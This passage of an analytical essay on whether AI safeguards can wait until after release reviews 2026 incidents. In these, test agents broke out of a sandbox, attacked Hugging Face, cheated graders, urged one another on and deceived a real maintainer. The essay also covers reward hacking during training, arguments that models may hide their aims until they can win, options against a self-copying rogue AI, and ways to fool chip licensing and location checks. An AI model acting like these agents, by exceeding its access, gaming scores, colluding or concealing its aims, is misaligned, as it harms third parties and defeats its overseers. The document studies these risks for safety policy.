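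On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The team running the test was reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

AISI therefore took about three days to notice the problem, then about an hour to understand it, decide what to do and act. It was quick in that last hour partly because malicious code on a public website, aimed at a named stranger, needs little interpretation. Stopping a test is also easy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff had only a test to stop on 27 June and they let it run.

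The three days would probably have been longer if the agent's activity had been less conspicuous. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network, which happened to catch the unusual traffic. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test itself. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive reason to grant access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

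A better barrier would have helped OpenAI, whose agents got past the limits on them, but not AISI, whose agents used the connection they already had. Even a network boundary proved correct enforces only the policy its owners chose, and AISI's policy allowed the traffic.

### Protection before training and testing

In both of these cases, deployment would have been too late a deadline for built-in protection, though it is the one advocates usually set. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it. AISI was testing configurations that the public cannot buy.

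Developers also switch off some of a model's protective filters during testing, because they can't measure how well it could attack if it refuses to try. OpenAI later checked how much difference this made and found that using the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

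This finding is good news about released models, and it suggests that the incident would have been much less likely in ordinary use. But if a model misbehaved in one run out of ten without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in a thousand, and a popular product reaches a thousand runs very quickly. The finding also shows how much protection was missing while OpenAI was testing the model's most dangerous skills.

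The agents' first unintended access happened even earlier, during training. A model's trained good behaviour cannot protect the process that is supposed to produce it, so protection during training has to come mostly from the surroundings, such as the network, the hardware and the people or systems monitoring the model.

Poor safeguards during training can also make a model behave worse later. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and searched for hidden files and grading code. The training rewarded some of this behavior. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and got a high score. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the security tests.

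OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. These measures took a good deal of time and engineering work.

Tests without internet access also reveal less about what a model would do on the open internet, so evaluators who close every connection may underestimate the danger they are trying to measure. AISI says it wants to keep its tests realistic while it tightens the controls. The need for realism is a reason to choose each connection carefully and monitor it, but hardly a reason to leave protection until release. The fifth step of the argument needs a stricter reading than usual, with "beforehand" meaning before the first run in which a capable system can act on anything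 outside its task.

### Alignment failure or security failure

People disagree about what went wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning that the systems' aims did not match what their makers wanted. People who hold this view expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging, because they think more capable agents will learn to conceal their reasoning.

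OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' conduct: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days without any effect on their scores.

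Some agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. One reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, paused, and then continued after another agent told it to proceed. Others refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". These refusals are somewhat encouraging, but a group of agents can still do damage even if several members decline.

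Security practitioners have mostly attributed the incident to a failure to take basic precautions. A panel at SANS, a security training organisation, summed up one of its conclusions as "Nothing in the attack was new, and that is the warning". The company noze judges that three ordinary configuration mistakes at Hugging Face turned a break-in into a serious incident. OpenAI had monitoring software that would have flagged the behaviour but had not switched it on for these tests.

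OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about, which counts against this reading. Installing every available update would not have stopped them. A security engineer could fairly reply that a well-designed system should have enough barriers to withstand the discovery of one unknown flaw, or even two. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is now redesigning its network so that no single break-in is enough to reach the internet.

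Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI should be treated as a normal technology, take a position in between. They regard the incidents as primarily a security problem and say that known methods would have prevented the one at Hugging Face. But they don't think thirty-year-old security practice is enough for AI agents. They say agents also require AI control, the discipline of limiting what agents can do even when they misbehave, and they expect it to need continual research as agents improve. They would put additional resources into control rather than alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

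Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. However, they see support for their view that dangerous behaviour will emerge gradually. The agents' conduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done.

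This dispute matters less to the case for built-in safeguards than its intensity suggests, because both camps want safeguards in place before the next test. They disagree about where to put them. Those who favour the alignment reading focus on the model, while those who favour the security reading focus on everything around it. On the evidence of these two incidents, the middle position looks the strongest, because the failures of control are well documented and several had remedies that were already available. Its weakness is that it relies on warnings continuing to come in time, which depends on agents remaining bad at concealment.

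### How far the evidence reaches

None of these systems was close to a superintelligence. Most of their actions at Hugging Face failed, and they sometimes got in each other's way. They were also trying to get test answers, which limited the harm they had reason to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

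The damage was small. The agents copied private data and code, which nobody can undo, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm had resulted. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the incidents about how long people take to respond, but very little about how long they would have to prevent serious damage. With the access they had by 12 July, agents trying to be destructive might have done permanent damage a day before Hugging Face cut them off. But people notice wiped servers much faster than copied files, so the response might also have come sooner.

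AISI also cannot say when, or whether, the most active agent in its tests understood that the people it was deceiving were real and not part of the exercise. If the agent believed they were fictional, its conduct is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive real people. But the maintainer it was pressing was real, so a safeguard would have had to work whatever the agent believed.

Two incidents are too few to establish a typical response time, and they are not a random sample, because response times can be measured only for incidents that someone eventually discovers. By mid-September, details had emerged of other unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, including an attempt to upload malicious software to a public code repository, and AISI was auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

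## Whether protection can wait until after release

Most software companies release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it. Phones get regular security patches because engineers keep finding mistakes they missed, and few people think the engineers should have found them all before selling the first phone. If the same practice works for very capable AI, the fifth step of the argument is too strong, because people could add the missing protection once they had learned what was needed.

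### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its version of this practice iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if a sudden jump separates toy systems from world-changing ones, developers can only practice for the jump, and should treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The contrast between these approaches is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and looked for misuse between stages.

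Public use reveals faults that tests miss, partly because it involves far more conversations. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, while in a product with a million conversations a day it will happen about ten times daily. Users also try things that testers never thought of. After about two years of selling access to its language models, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

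Staged release limits the harm done while a developer learns how a model fails. The developer gives a small group access, watches closely and lets more people in only after fixing the problems it finds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model that works alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered, such as working around the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that checks a whole run, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

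This is decent evidence that repairs after limited use can work, but OpenAI could make them only because it was already monitoring the model and could switch it off. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar strategy for early human-level AI, focusing on catching and correcting a model with the wrong aims, even if nobody knows how to give it the right ones. So some protection can wait until after release, but detection and the off-switch have to be there from the start.

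A developer also learns only about the activity it monitors. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. In the account, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards since restoring access. That statement covered internal use of one model, whereas the agents in the break-in were taking a security test without the company's reasoning monitors.

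OpenAI doesn't claim that release will always be the right way to learn. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the model had made but not the model itself.

### When the first failure is the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that at some level of capability people can no longer learn from failure, because nobody survives it. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, distinguishes the period Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, from the period After, when it would succeed if it tried and so must never try. Developers can run their tests only Before, but the results have to hold After.

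An AI has less to gain from misbehaving while it can't win against humans, so it has good reason to behave well then, whatever it wants. In supplementary material for their book, which readers quote in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a colleague called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The trial reveals little, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up if he abuses his power. MIRI adds that "lay low and act nice" is so obvious a strategy that even fairly unintelligent people manage it.

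A standard statistical rule shows what is missing. If a system misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

so ten thousand clean runs let a tester say with 95% confidence that the system misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. The rule assumes that future runs are like the tested ones. If the system behaves differently when it has a real chance to take over, only runs with such a chance count towards n. Before the first of those, n is zero and the rule gives no limit at all.

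Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA's engineers couldn't visit the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. Similarly, people can correct an AI after release only while the means of correction still works. MIRI expects an AI with the wrong goal to treat any attempt to change that goal as an obstacle.

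NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, despite ground tests. It went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test chamber had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky grants that all this knowledge helped and that the mission would have failed sooner without it.

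The examples also support a more hopeful reading. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when it received the bad update, and Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that people landed on the moon at the first attempt. They managed it by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky answers that NASA understood its machines far better than AI developers understand theirs. This seems right about today's models, whose developers generally can't explain why a model made a particular choice.

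### Whether milder failures come first

Carlsmith distinguishes the claim that people get only one try at something from the claim that they can't learn anything useful beforehand, which people often confuse. For example, somebody who opens a bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, but has good reason to expect that it doesn't. Yudkowsky accepts that people will learn from weaker AIs and complains that his critics keep answering a claim he never made. According to one reply to his 2026 post, the remaining disagreement is about how much of that learning will still apply to a superintelligence.

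The case for waiting depends on milder failures of the same kind coming before the dangerous ones, early enough for people to notice and understand them. A review on the legal site Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open.

In the discussion of *A non-review*, an alignment researcher argues that there will be a long series of AI models, doing an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's. For models to reach the most senior jobs without any warning, every one of them would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. An early model would also have to want nothing less than to take over the world, yet be content to leave that to a later model. The researcher thinks people are more likely to have many chances and waste them all than to have only one. Another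 participant adds that a model with a 10% chance of success might rebel anyway because it expects stronger models to replace it, which would give people a warning.

The critics reply that monitoring gets its real test only when an AI is able to take over. A developer may catch a hundred crude schemes and still miss one short thought in which a model decides not to consider a takeover until it could win. Repairs can make this worse, because a company under pressure to sell a model will tend to fix the failures that annoy customers, leaving the faults that are hardest to see.

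The incidents of summer 2026 fit the optimists' prediction, because people discovered them while the damage was still small. They also fit the researcher's worry about wasted chances, given how OpenAI's staff handled the early warnings. Small failures probably do give warning of most faults, including security holes, misread instructions and reckless persistence, so developers can reasonably leave some protection against these until after release. Deliberate concealment is less likely to give such warning, because a system that is good at hiding its aims also hides its small failures. Developers therefore have much less reason to expect a second chance with concealment.

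Carlsmith also asks whether people ever have to face a single decisive try. They would if one AI gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they could prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender. The AIs would then together hold most of the power, and could take over if they coordinated. They might also take over without coordinating if a war or a natural disaster led several of them to seize power at about the same time. People have a better chance of dealing with each attempt before the next if the attempts are spaced further apart.

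### Recalling a system that has spread

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching off the servers. But if the AI has copied itself to other people's machines, somebody has to find and stop every copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three emergency measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumes an AI so dangerous that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he says they would probably be better wherever people know which machines to target.

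The most drastic measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre at ground level, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy the small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and big data centres may have similar shielding. One explosion also produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, the United States would need

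(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150

explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might take them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this is a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but the copies would keep running. The companies that run the internet's backbone could shut it down by withdrawing the routing information that directs traffic. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government would have to gain control of foreign firms almost simultaneously. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would be easier to shut down because American organisations operate most of its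 root servers. But many other machines keep copies of its records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, so losing the system might barely affect it.

Cutting the physical connections would be more robust, but there are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and some 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest would take other routes, including satellites and private cables. A shutdown by any of these methods would disrupt banks, public safety services and industrial control systems, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies of the system without using the internet.

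Vermeer's last option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. This option would do the least damage to infrastructure, and the hunter could use whole data centres while its target had to steal capacity wherever it could. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others but highly speculative. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but one with enough freedom to win could become a second rogue AI. People would also have to trust the hunter to stay under control during an emergency caused by their failure to control another AI.

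Choosing an option also takes time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before any crisis, and that the lack of good remedies makes prevention more important.

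### Models with public weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download and run it. These developers can then no longer pause the model, monitor its use or make users install a fix. They can publish a better version, but people who saved the old one can keep using it. Staged release still works until the last stage, when the weights are published, because nobody can undo that step.

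People who have the weights can also retrain the model and remove restraints that its developer put in. OpenAI says that anyone thinking of sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious user could feasibly modify them. This makes testing before release much harder, because testers have to judge how the model could behave after it is modified as well as how it behaves now. Retraining also limits built-in protection, because a safeguard that exists only in the weights lasts only until someone who has them removes it.

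Public weights also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff used an open model to investigate the break-in after commercial models refused. But public weights give a rogue AI something to copy, as Palisade's tests showed.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses protecting banks, power companies and other likely targets from attack by a superintelligence. If they could withstand such an attack, even a publicly available superintelligence would no longer threaten humanity's existence. This would be hard to achieve. People could keep strengthening the defences after a model's release, but each target would need its protection before somebody attacked it.

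### What the law requires before release

A law can require a developer to test a model, to report the results or to have a safeguard that works. Only the last requirement would be enough under this argument, because a developer can test a model and report the results without having a working safeguard.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duty before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force, with fines possible since August | Test the model, then assess and mitigate serious risks |
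| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework |
| US framework under an executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government access up to 30 days ahead |

The EU comes closest to requiring a working safeguard, because under the AI Act developers must mitigate the risks they find. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the developer largely decides what counts as acceptable. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw or recall a model, but that power is much less effective once outsiders have the model's weights.

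California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so it is only as strict as each company's own promises. Usefully, the framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which a rule about public release would miss. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have come close to requiring a working safeguard, but the governor and legislators later agreed on duties modelled on California's.

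The federal order expressly creates no licence requirement, but the government has gone further in practice, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. This shows that a government can have a model recalled while its developer still controls access to it.

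RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports how 24 American specialists rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists had limited optimism about most of the measures and grew more sceptical with each round. The study predates all three American rules, but none of those rules requires proof that a safeguard works.

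### Not building the system yet

If nobody can show that a safeguard works, people can also decline to build the system. Yudkowsky thinks a good engineer would. He argues that an aerospace engineer would refuse to make a contagious virus that safely reverses ageing, because NASA's careful procedures start from a design that ought to work, and nobody has one for such a virus. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence. MIRI believes people will probably have to delay superintelligence for a long time, perhaps while several generations of researchers work on the problem. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate, verifiable and worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with international treaties and monitoring of computing hardware.

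Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the narrower proposal that developers build powerful AI tools but avoid systems that combine great autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI. The cap on running an AI would also limit how fast it can operate, which affects how much time people have to respond. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make specialised AI chips, partly with security features in the chips themselves.

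The most obvious difficulty is competition, because a company or country that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Aguirre replies that the competitors are mistaken about what they would gain, since a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it. If he is right, every government has a selfish reason to join a halt, but the halt depends on governments believing him. They also have other dangers to weigh. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as possible catastrophes, alongside loss of control. A halt could increase the risk of war if one power suspected another of cheating.

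Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can tell what it is computing. Enforcement would probably also become harder with time, because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as methods improve. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap on computing power, and eventually it might apply to equipment that ordinary businesses own.

Delaying release also postpones any good the technology would do. Aguirre expects AI tools to provide most of these benefits, including medical advances, without the danger. That may be too hopeful for problems that require a system to work independently across many fields.

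Some people who take the danger seriously would rather prepare for superintelligence than try to stop it. One reader of MIRI's statement thinks three years of working with near-human AI before superintelligence arrived would make a takeover about three times less likely, and wonders whether people should focus on using that time well. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it.

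A halt also needs a condition to end it. Aguirre would let developers build the most capable systems only after they give extensive guarantees that the systems are safe and controllable. If nobody can ever give such guarantees, a halt on these terms will be permanent.

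## Protections built into hardware

An AI that copies itself to a machine nobody knows about still needs chips to run on. The most capable models need specialised AI chips, which only a few companies make. If those chips worked only while somebody kept renewing their permission, people could halt every copy without finding it, by withholding renewal. Vermeer's emergency measures were so drastic largely because this option wasn't available.

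Phones already contain much of the technology needed for these protections. As Aguirre (2025) points out in *How to not build AGI*, most phones install only approved operating systems, and an owner can make a lost phone useless to whoever finds it. Some AI chips have similar features, though nobody yet uses them to require authorization before a chip can run.

### How a chip refuses to run

The scheme relies on digital signatures. Somebody with a private key, which is a long secret number, can use it to sign a message. Anybody with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine but can't forge one. A chip that stores a regulator's public key can therefore check that a permission is genuine without containing any secret that would let the chip's owner forge one. The chip also has its own private key, stored where ordinary software can't read it, which it uses to prove its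 identity.

When the chip powers on, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware (the low-level code that operates the device) before running it, so an owner can't load an altered version with the controls removed. To stop an owner from loading an old version signed before the controls existed, the chip keeps the lowest version number it will accept in a counter that can only go up.

The firmware then looks for a licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which the licence is a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and states how much work the chip may do. The chip verifies the regulator's signature, that the licence is for this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops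 and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Attestation lets the regulator confirm remotely that these checks are in place. The chip uses its private key to sign a report on its firmware version and the licences it has used. Without the report, an owner could quietly keep the old firmware, or stockpile licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them.

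These protections can fail if somebody opens the hardware, so the last component is tamper detection. Sensors in a sealed enclosure can trigger a circuit that wipes the chip's keys or permanently disables the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A simpler enclosure only shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this lower standard is the right one, as it is in nuclear inspections. That seems reasonable for a treaty between governments that fear being caught, but the simpler enclosure is less useful against a fast-moving AI, because the inspector may arrive after the damage is done.

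Four main proposals use these components.

| Proposal | What it blocks | Who holds the key | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | All use of a chip after its permission runs out | One or more regulators | Detailed designs |
| Location checks | Undetected use outside approved places | The chipmaker or authority running the reference servers | Prototype, with a product in development |
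| Limits on links | Joining chips into a large cluster | Whoever approves the connections | Proposal |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever the current rules forbid | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | Early research |

### Licences that expire

A chip's owner controls its network connection and can block a remote "stop" command, as somebody hiding stolen chips would. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore uses a deadman's switch, like the pedal that brakes a train when the driver's foot comes off it. The chip stops if no new licence arrives, so disconnecting it from the network eventually stops it.

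This is only partly a built-in protection in the sense of the five-step argument, because people still have to notice a problem, understand it and decide to withhold the next licence. The hardware shortens only the time needed to act on that decision, though without it, stopping copies scattered across the world could take months.

The 2024 design needs only new firmware. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip already has the required security features, and Petrie estimated that a developer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. But an attacker with the right equipment might defeat the few components that perform the check.

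Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of small circuits. Each one does a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without disrupting the work they do. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 400 million of the roughly 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%. That share is small enough to be practical, but the circuits have to be built into a new generation of chips.

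### Choosing how long a licence lasts

Suppose every chip must renew its licence every L hours, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. If the regulator stops renewing, all the chips stop within L hours, and after t hours a share 1 − t/L are still running. An AI that is copying itself meanwhile follows the earlier doubling formula multiplied by that share:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d) × (1 − t/L)

This assumes that the copies spread to licensed chips at random and don't run short of targets. If L is less than about 1.44 times the doubling time d, the number of copies falls from the moment of the decision. If L is longer, the number grows for a while, until licences expire fast enough to outpace the copying.

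The table uses the two doubling times derived earlier from Palisade's tests, 63 and 131 minutes. It also gives the cost of mistakenly stopping 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, if the regulator reverses the stop after six hours.

| L | Peak number of copies, d = 63 min | Peak number of copies, d = 131 min | Rent lost in a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | $1.1 million |
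| 24 hours | About 180,000 | About 100 | $150,000 |
| 168 hours | As many as there are chips | As many as there are chips | $21,000 |

The lost rent falls as L rises because fewer licences run out during the six hours. If the stop lasts h hours, each chip loses an average of h²/(2L) hours when h is less than L, and h − L/2 hours when h is greater.

Only the hourly licence prevents growth in both cases, though one of about an hour and a half would also be just short enough. A daily licence leaves time for many copies to be made. They would all stop by the end of the day, but some might already have moved to unlicensed machines or done permanent damage. No practical licence would have helped against a worm like Slammer, which needed only ten minutes to spread and ran on ordinary servers.

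A failure of the licensing service has the same effect as a mistaken stop, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That duration is sensible against a smuggler but uncomfortably long against software that doubles every hour or two. An hourly licence would expire sooner, but it would be less reliable than a weekly one.

Lost rent also understates the harm from a stop, because a hospital whose diagnostic software stops for six hours loses much more than the rent. Regulators who know this may hesitate to stop anything, which delays the decision. The lost computing time alone is fairly modest, though, since one mistaken full-day stop each year would waste about 0.3% of annual capacity.

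Existing chips may not support short licences. In the firmware design, each used licence takes up a little permanent memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of spare bits. Over five years, weekly renewals would use about 260 bits and hourly renewals nearly 44,000. Alternatively, the chip could send a fresh random number with every request and accept only a licence made for that number, so it wouldn't need to keep a record of used licences.

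The choice of L matters most when people notice trouble quickly. In the OpenAI incident, 54 days passed before the alert that exposed the agents' activity, and a daily licence would have added at most one more day.

### Location checks and limits on links

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

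maximum distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues note that this method can usually show only which country a chip is in.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. That is very little for a company like Nvidia. Somebody has already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

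Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to cheat. An owner can hide a chip's position by slowing its replies, or use an unusually fast private line to make it seem to be somewhere else. Someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the measurements. The check also can't locate a chip while it is being shipped to a customer. But the older methods have problems too. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, after the real ones had gone to China.

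A location check would help governments keep track of chips. A licensing scheme or a halt on development would be hard to enforce with thousands of chips missing. The check would not directly stop a runaway AI, which could easily pass it from inside an approved data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring new chips to attest to their location in order to function. Whoever runs the landmarks used to verify location could then switch off chips by refusing to answer them.

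Aguirre suggests giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, enforced in hardware, which would cap the size of any cluster. An escaped AI then couldn't combine chips it had taken over in different places into a supercomputer, or train a much larger successor. The cap wouldn't affect a small model that fits on one chip, like the one that spread through four countries in Palisade's experiment.

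### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would let the people in charge change the rules after the chips had left the factory, without replacing hardware. A 2024 memo on the website of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, set out this requirement and another, that nobody should be able to bypass the check without ruining the chip.

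*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect or encrypt the data and stop any work that breaks a rule. The paper is the first part of a project by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

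Guarantee processors could, for example, enforce a limit on the computation used to train a model. Each processor would count the calculations behind every intermediate result and attach a signed receipt. When results from several chips are combined, the processors would add up the receipts without counting any calculation twice. They could then certify that training stayed under the limit without revealing the data or the model's design. They would block any step that would exceed the limit.

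The same machinery could make a chip stop training a model that scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. That would provide protection during training, where the 2026 incidents showed it was missing. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

Their rule for moving models between machines bears more directly on self-copying. The guarantee processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. A copy sent to a rented server would be useless, even if nobody detected the transfer. The rule can't protect a model whose weights are already public.

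The design also reduces the disruption from shutdowns caused by a regulator's mistake. When a licence runs out, the chip could fall back on a set of basic uses that everyone has agreed are safe, such as work on a small cluster, instead of stopping altogether. The processors would have to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, or block the chip from running.

In the second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne aim to have the system ready for big data centres by 2027. Their estimates make that look optimistic for a version built into the chip. They allow one to four years to add it to the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use in frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Replacing a server's network card with a secure one would be faster,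 but an attacker could disconnect the card more easily.

Ansari classifies on-chip metering, which counts a chip's calculations, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari worries more about timing, because governments can impose such features while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and development could take about as long as their dominance lasts.

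### Attacks on the hardware

Secure start-up has a known physical weakness. Petrie and Aarne explain that on an unprotected device, briefly disturbing the power supply during the signature check can make the chip accept unsigned firmware. The attack takes skill and equipment, and repeating it on thousands of chips would be hard.

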